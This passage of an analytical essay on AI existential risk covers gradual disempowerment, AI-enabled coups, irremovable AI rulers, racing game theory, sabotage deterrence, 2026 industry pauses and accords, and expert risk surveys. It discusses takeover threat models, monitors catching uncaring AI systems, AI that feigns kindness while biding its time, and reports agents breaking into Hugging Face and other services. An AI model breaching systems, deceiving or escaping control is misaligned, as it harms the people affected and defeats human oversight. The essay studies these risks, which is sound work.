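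Unemployment and hiring are also hard to interpret. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low while jobs disappeared. Hiring might fall before layoffs rise, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone, but employers also hire less in an ordinary slump.

Productivity might be a better guide. If machines were doing a large part of people's work, output per hour should be jumping. But the jump could come late, as it did when factories adopted electricity, and it would not show who received the extra income.

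Forecasts don't settle the matter either. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable. A healthy labour market wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete. For the next few years, the statistics may look much the same whether or not their theory is right.

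People's political leverage depends on which jobs they keep as well as on how much they earn, so even a reliable forecast of labour's share of income would not be enough to predict it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods need human workers by their nature. Concertgoers, for example, pay partly to see human beings perform, so wages might never fall to zero. But the government could carry on as usual through a strike by all singers, though not through one by all police or power workers.

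### Whether voters and owners would stay in charge

People would still be able to vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI systems to operate through, lists several policies they could vote for. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI-run corporation grow only as it built up a record of trustworthiness. They could also require developers to train their systems in different ways, so that the systems don't all share the same goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people don't lose power just by delegating tasks. A city that lets software run its traffic lights has lost no power if the council can take the job back.

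The fourth premise seems to describe a tendency that established institutions can resist. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them, in part because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and still is one.

Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among people whose work is still needed, and that the officials who count their votes and the police who would enforce the result are humans who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen a society in which almost no one's work was needed.

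Another objection is that past automation didn't end democracy. Machines replaced weavers and farmhands while the right to vote was spreading. Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people needed for the rest, so states still depended on them. That is consistent with their theory, but it also means the theory hasn't yet been tested in the case they fear, where states no longer depend on people.

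Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states may stop caring about citizens whose labour has no economic value. But he sees little argument that the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, since a chief executive whose system obeys instructions can tell it to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, a monarchy can keep its formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it.

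These examples support Davidson's argument at least as much as they weaken it. The aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, who had ambitions of their own, and Charles I gave up his only when he was executed. An obedient AI system has no such ambitions. For every human being to lose power, either the systems must have goals that conflict with their owners' or the owners must choose to trade away their control, perhaps to keep up with a rival. Kulveit and colleagues make a much better case that most people could lose power than that everyone could.

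Mohseni reaches a similar result from bargaining theory. If several groups can supply something that AI needs, they undercut one another and none gains leverage. A group has leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of his examples, a small group with that kind of control stays well off until AI hardly needs humans. Long before then, everyone else's welfare depends on how that group and the AI choose to treat them.

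### Seizing power with fewer helpers

The people who control AI might also take power quickly and on purpose. Davidson finds this more worrying than a gradual loss of control, because a coup carried out with AI would concentrate power among fewer people.

Nobody can seize a country alone. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they had tanks in the middle of Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, and obeyed whoever controlled them, plotters would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

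Solving misalignment would not remove this danger and might increase it, because a system that does exactly what its controller wants would also carry out illegal orders. A country could reduce the risk by building military AI that refuses illegal orders, or that acts only when several independent officials agree.

Plotters could use this method only in a country that had already automated much of its army and administration. The slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore make a sudden takeover possible, even if each step towards automation looked harmless when the government took it.

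A successful coup would be a disaster for the people living under the new regime, but most dictatorships end. Dictators die, their guards turn on them, or they lose wars. AI guards would remove the second danger. To become an existential catastrophe, the regime would also have to survive its founder's death and have no foreign enemy able to defeat it. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that AI would make coups easier.

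### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

Drift and coups both look bad partly because we imagine a bad ruler. Suppose instead that an AI system governs the world kindly and well, and has ended war and hunger. People marry, quarrel, paint and worship as they please, and the system responds when they complain. But nobody can overrule it or remove it, which raises the question of whether the human world has ended.

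Republican political theory gives a reason to be uneasy about losing control even to a benevolent AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which is subjection to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may spend his days as he likes, but only because the master lets him. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Pettit's theory to AI. On this view, even the kindest ruler makes its subjects unfree if they have no control over it.

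In this scenario, everyone is alive and most people are better off than they were. But humanity has permanently lost control over its own affairs, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definitions, even without extinction.

If people could dismiss the ruler by referendum but never wanted to, their daily lives would be the same as in the original example, but few of them would call their situation a catastrophe. The loss in the original example is that they can't remove the ruler if they change their minds. This matters because a ruler's idea of kindness may be wrong. For example, an irremovable ruler with the opinions of a humane European of 1700 would probably have kept slavery.

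You could reply that this ruler is competent, so it would have discovered that slavery is wrong. If so, people lose only their standing as adults, because they become permanent wards. That seems to me a real loss, but a far smaller one than the death of everyone. But the people in the example couldn't tell a kind ruler from one that is merely biding its time, so anyone asked to install such a ruler should treat its kindness as a gamble.

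Rost asks whether rule by a far more capable system could ever be legitimate. Superior knowledge is not enough to make it so. Your doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to lock your fridge. The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more promising idea, that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, even if they can't follow its reasoning.

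This works tolerably well for central banks. Few citizens understand monetary policy, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and eventually replace them. If the bank is secretive, legislators can still track inflation and replace the officials. Rost argues that these checks would all fail together against a far more capable ruler, because each requires overseers who can judge the ruler's performance for themselves. The ruler would also understand the measures of its success better than anyone else and could influence them.

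Rost probably overstates how little people could judge. They could easily tell whether their children were hungry, though it would be much harder to tell whether the ruler had quietly prevented some better future. But even a correct judgment would be useless if they couldn't act on it. An irremovable ruler could lose its right to rule under Raz's test and still stay in power.

Rost's standards give mixed results when applied to existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, for example, while a secret algorithm that American judges consult in sentencing partly fails the test of legitimacy. Rost uses these findings to answer the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. They show that the standards can distinguish between human institutions. They won't convince someone who thinks only outcomes matter, although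 that person still needs a way to find out when outcomes are bad.

A democracy could also end up with such a ruler without choosing it. Rost describes legislatures that hand an AI system one field of policy after another because it has done well in the previous ones. Each vote is democratic and may be sensible, but together the votes could leave the legislature with nothing to decide.

### From disempowerment to extinction

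None of this would kill anyone, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could lead to extinction. People need a lot of land, energy and raw materials. AI-run businesses that could use these more profitably would outbid people for them, and food and shelter would become unaffordable. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans need. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and thinks the last people would probably die between 2040 and 2050.

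Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and can adapt. At least three things would have to be true. AI systems would have to want the resources that people need to survive. People would have to be unable to keep those resources by law or by force. And everyone with power, human or machine, would have to care too little to keep even a small population alive.

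The first of these is plausible if AI systems have open-ended goals. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, and a system whose goals always required more energy could cover much of that farmland with solar panels. Mohseni grants that growth would make people cheap to support, but a system with open-ended goals and no concern for people would still gain something from every acre it took.

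The third condition is the hardest to meet. To go extinct, humans would have to be unwanted as well as useless. Mohseni notes that most of America's horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But horses did not die out, because some people like having them around.

Competition among AI systems might eventually cause people to lose control of society without a sudden disaster. In Mohseni's model, systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Suppose caring systems leave 10% of their resources to people and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the uncaring systems and take a quarter of what those systems have, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5%. That is less than the 10% that caring systems give up, so the uncaring systems take over. If the monitors caught half of them, the average penalty would be 12.5% and the caring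 systems would survive. The outcome therefore depends on enforcement, and on whether people or trustworthy machines still control it.

The writer Matthew Barnett offered a much more hopeful comparison in reply to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret what industrialisation did to the aristocracy. But the aristocrats' descendants could vote, take jobs and use the courts in the society that replaced theirs. Barnett's comparison is reassuring only if people keep a similar place in an economy run by AI.

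The argument that disempowerment would lead to extinction is therefore much weaker than the argument for disempowerment itself. It also relies on an assumption that the gradual argument was supposed to avoid. Institutions can gradually stop serving people even if every AI system does what its owner asks. For this to kill everyone, the owners would have to want that or let it happen, or the systems would have to pursue their own goals at the expense of human life.

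## Whether rival states and companies can hold back

People who fear dangerous AI may build it anyway, because they expect a rival to build it if they don't. For example, the head of Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026). A stronger claim is that competition leaves nobody a choice, so someone would build a system even if everyone agreed that it might kill them.

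### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When no authority stands above states, a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer, even if nobody wanted a war.

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't invade anyone, so a neighbour may not mind it. AI is more like a weapon that can be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own computers or break into someone else's, and its training looks the same from outside in either case.

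Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote his last book, *Genesis* (2024), with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. They expect states to rush to be first with AGI because it could out-think and outfight any opponent, and they warn of "a security dilemma of existential nature". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the research centre Perry World House, replies that their account contradicts itself. It has AI both determining the world's order and destabilising it, and it has leaders losing trust in their best intelligence while machines kill with great precision. Lindsay thinks such stories can support any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

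The claims in each pair can both be true. Gunpowder upset one political order and shaped the next, and a missile can hit its intended target precisely even if the intelligence was wrong, as at Minab.

Lindsay's doubts about the value of winning the race are more damaging. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) points out that the United States failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite its advanced forces. He argues that AI may make an army stronger but may also make war cheaper, give states more to fight over and leave them less sure who would win, so its overall effect on national security is indeterminate. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, which is hard to accept after the progress of 2026, but his point about war doesn't depend on that forecast. If he is right, the winner of a race might gain much less than Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie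 expect. Leaders may still race if they believe winning would be decisive, and books that promote this belief make a race more likely.

### A racing game

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how beliefs about the danger affect a race. Two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race to build a powerful AI system. Leaving aside any danger, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A catastrophe would subtract 100 from each side's payoff, whoever caused it.

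Suppose first that the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% with one racer and 0.55% with two. A 0.5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 0.5, so a lone racer's expected payoff is 3.5 and its rival's is 0.5. Each cell lists your payoff, then your rival's.

| Low risk | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| You race | 3.5, 0.5 | 1.45, 1.45 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that one racer creates a 5% risk and two together create a 5.5% risk.

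| High risk | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | −4, −1 |
| You race | −1, −4 | −3.5, −3.5 |

If your rival holds back, holding back gets you 3 rather than −1, but if your rival races, racing is slightly better, at −3.5 rather than −4. Belief in the danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This happens once a lone racer's risk passes 1%, because winning the race is worth only one point more than mutual restraint.

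Rivals may need only a little trust in each other to hold back, and they need less the more dangerous racing seems. Let p be the chance that your rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p − 4(1 − p) to you, and racing is worth −p − 3.5(1 − p), so holding back is the better choice if p is above one in nine. If the risks were lower, at 1.2% with one racer and 1.7% with two, p would have to be above 71%.

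A race can start even if only one side doubts the danger. Suppose you believe the risk is 5%, but your rival believes it is only 0.5%. Your rival will race whatever you do. You can foresee this, so you race as well, even though you expect the result to be terrible for both of you. This is the best case for the claim that competition forces people to build what they fear.

But the case depends on a second racer adding little risk. If two racers created a 7% risk instead of 5.5%, you would get −5 by joining the race and −4 by staying out, so holding back would be better even if your rival races. "They will build it anyway" is a good excuse only if your joining adds little risk. It may add a lot if a close race leaves the leader no time to install safety measures.

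Inspection can help even when neither side is very frightened. In the low-risk game, suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability v, early enough to erase its head start, and the other side then races too. The expected payoff from cheating is 3.5(1 − v) + 1.45v, which is less than the payoff of 3 from holding back if v is above about 24%. Inspectors can miss most cheating and still deter it. In the high-risk game, inspectors mainly reassure each side that the other is holding back. This is harder with more rivals. If five companies are each 80% likely to hold back, independently, the chance that all five do so is about 33%.

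### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats might restrain states that don't trust one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. A state that saw a rival trying this would disable the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

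In principle, the threat of sabotage can deter racing. If sabotage would leave a lone racer in the low-risk game with 2 instead of 3.5, racing is not worthwhile when the chance of sabotage is above one in three. But it is hard to know when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Rivals can't detect better algorithms by counting data centres from satellites.

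A state that can't tell how close its rival is will be tempted to strike early. The rival will then want to bury and guard its data centres, which will look like preparation for a bid, so the security dilemma returns. The threat to strike may also lack credibility because, as Lindsay notes, revealing a secret capability helps an opponent counter it.

Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor is a discouraging precedent for sabotage. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Threats of sabotage may delay an open bid for dominance, but they do not slow rival companies within the same country.

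### Changing the world order

Bostrom thinks the problem may come from invention itself rather than from any particular rivalry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

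"By default" refers to three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing harm, no world authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary so much that some will use a destructive technology if they can. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, civilisation is likely to survive only if the first or second feature changes. In one of Bostrom's examples, a state can safely strike first with nuclear weapons, so even peaceful leaders have reason to attack before another state does. Better policing of individuals would not help there, because the states themselves would need some authority above them.

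Bostrom treats the existence of a black ball as an open question, so his argument can't show that AI is one. His remedy is also dangerous, because an authority able to stop every race might need illiberal powers and could become the kind of permanent, repressive world government that he lists as an existential risk.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that people can avoid both anarchy and a world state through a republican arrangement in which the members restrain one another. He argues that anarchy becomes intolerable once people everywhere can destroy one another, but that rule from a single centre is also dangerous. His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias but gave up the right to make war on each other. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the great powers might open their laboratories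 to one another's inspectors without obeying a common ruler.

This seems the more attractive goal, although the American case shows how hard it is to achieve. The states shared a language and had fought a common enemy, but they still went to war with each other, and more than 600,000 people died.

### The nuclear precedent

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that bans and pauses are futile because many nations would never give up abilities that their adversaries are developing. He wants the United States to match its adversaries' technology while governments, companies and professional bodies keep talking and build informal norms.

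The early history of nuclear weapons supports him. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. They never agreed, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

The United States and the Soviet Union held back on nuclear weapons where each could check on the other. Their test ban of 1963 covered the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space, where other countries could detect an explosion. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

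The ban on biological weapons, by contrast, did not restrain the Soviet Union. States signed it in 1972 without any system of inspection, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its weapons programme despite its legal obligations.

AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. A state that gives up a bomb loses only a weapon, but one that gives up an advanced AI system also loses its potential benefits for hospitals and businesses. Enriching uranium requires a large, specialised plant, whereas a thief needs little equipment to copy a finished AI model. Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons can do, while people still disagree about whether AI could do anything comparable. On the other hand, very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. An agreement about building new systems would therefore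 be easier to check than one about using existing ones.

### Companies that stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August. In September it paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

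These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, but that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI paused later that month without waiting for an agreement.

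This restraint was limited, however. The September pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and the company alone decided when to resume. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. The pause may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seems. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and pausing training could free some of that power for customers.

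OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to believe in the danger, because its own agents had caused the trouble. It is harder for a company to stop because of something that happened to a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urges every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He also thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

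### Limits that rivals could check

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more lasting form of restraint. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, and to have safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

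That is only a declaration, so OpenAI could change its mind without breaking any law. It also lets the laboratories set the limits. In an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said it wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

Any shared limit requires a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss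 and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Some of his figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

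Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Limiting only the first stage of training, he adds, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Arms control failed in a similar way after 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers and then put more warheads on each missile. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would close some of the gaps, but someone would still have to check the figures that companies report about themselves.

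Lindsay writes that rivals can make promises more credible by accepting a loss they can't recover or by limiting their own future choices. Pachocki did the first when he published OpenAI's figures, despite acknowledging that they showed competitors where the company stood. But publishing them leaves OpenAI free to train whatever it likes.

Anthropic has come closer to binding itself. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check the company's safety practices and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them. Rivals can observe this, so it directly addresses the problem of trust. The commitment would be stronger if the company couldn't end the arrangement, but that would take a law. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require such evaluators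 and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because of legal difficulties, perhaps competition law's restrictions on agreements between rivals.

Critics ask why Anthropic should have any say in the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, a rule that slows everyone equally also protects the leader's position, so the companies and countries that are behind have the least reason to accept it.

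### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

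The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in December the White House asked the companies to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice. But none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race to build more capable models. The accord contributes to restraint mainly by providing auditors who could one day check compliance with real limits.

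The American and Chinese governments have promised each other even less. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in a crisis, because a government has less reason to retaliate if it learns that its power grid was attacked by runaway agents rather than a foreign military.

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military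 SI* (2026), neither side put this in a written statement after the talks.

Even a signed promise of human control would be hard to verify, because it concerns software and procedures that outsiders can't see. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy its wording. The promise would also leave both countries free to build more powerful systems.

The measure with the clearest legal force restrains Chinese laboratories rather than American ones. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, companies need licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. It might manage both if it offered to relax the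 controls in return for inspections. Without such an offer, Chinese leaders have good reason to see the controls as an attempt to win the race, and they have less reason to hold back if they expect the United States not to.

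## How to reason about a disaster that has never happened

In the racing game, each side did better by racing when a lone racer created a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, but both could sensibly hold back when the risk was 5%. Real governments and companies can't look up the risk, because AI has never killed everyone and there are no past cases to count. Experts' estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

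### What researchers and forecasters say

The best-known survey is one that AI Impacts ran in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the answers of AI researchers, who saw one of three questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives these results:

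| What might cause the disaster | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean is far above the median, or middle answer, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Someone who quotes 5%, 10% or 16% from this survey may be quoting it correctly, but none of these figures is the chance that everyone will die, because they also cover outcomes in which people survive but are powerless.

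The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among researchers asked about loss of control as among those asked about AI in general. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many of them had no settled number in mind. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked.

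Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined because many of them took the viewpoint of people who already fear AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer near 50% to a similar question, but people who go to an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most.

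Two large expert surveys from 2026 estimate the risk of disasters smaller than the end of the world. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people but could leave billions alive. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. In that survey, $100 billion of damage, less than Hurricane Katrina caused, was enough to count as catastrophic.

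Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give lower figures for extinction itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average. AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points.

Some people who build AI give much higher estimates. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, in a post viewed over 110 million times, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He called the risk from existing models "low",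 according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), so his estimate is mostly about systems nobody has built yet.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (quoted in Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). A takeover might leave people alive, and "high" could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another.

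### Why experts disagree

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, puts it at effectively zero. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites both and finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the central ideas of AI safety. This finding doesn't show which side is right, because people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Worried experts therefore can't infer from it that the sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

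Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on a popular technology podcast had said about AI. They compared optimists with pessimists to find the premises where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, about 40% of these disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could cause extinction.

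Evidence can settle a dispute about causes, though perhaps not quickly. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months examining their differences and hardly changed their minds.

Track records don't show whose forecast to trust either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI will cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how some of the tournament's short-term predictions had turned out by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

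Across all 38 questions that the organisers could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters held no distinctive view of long-term risk, so we can't infer that the experts are also right about extinction. AI researchers make large mistakes about AI too. Those who answered the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by November 2026 it had solved several famous ones.

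Expert testimony is therefore good evidence that the danger deserves investigation, but poor evidence for any particular probability. If an engineer says her own bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing, the bridge is worth inspecting even if she made up the number.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate your chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers can estimate the risk from thousands of smaller impacts because the physics is the same. AI has no comparable record or theory. For example, we can't use the extinction of other animals to predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

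Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who has often been right may still exaggerate rare dangers without this showing in their record. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of each event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. By one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

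That enormous figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. Extended testing could therefore expose a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of ordinary rare events. The more serious problem is that it couldn't show that skill at predicting floods and coups carries over to predicting human extinction.

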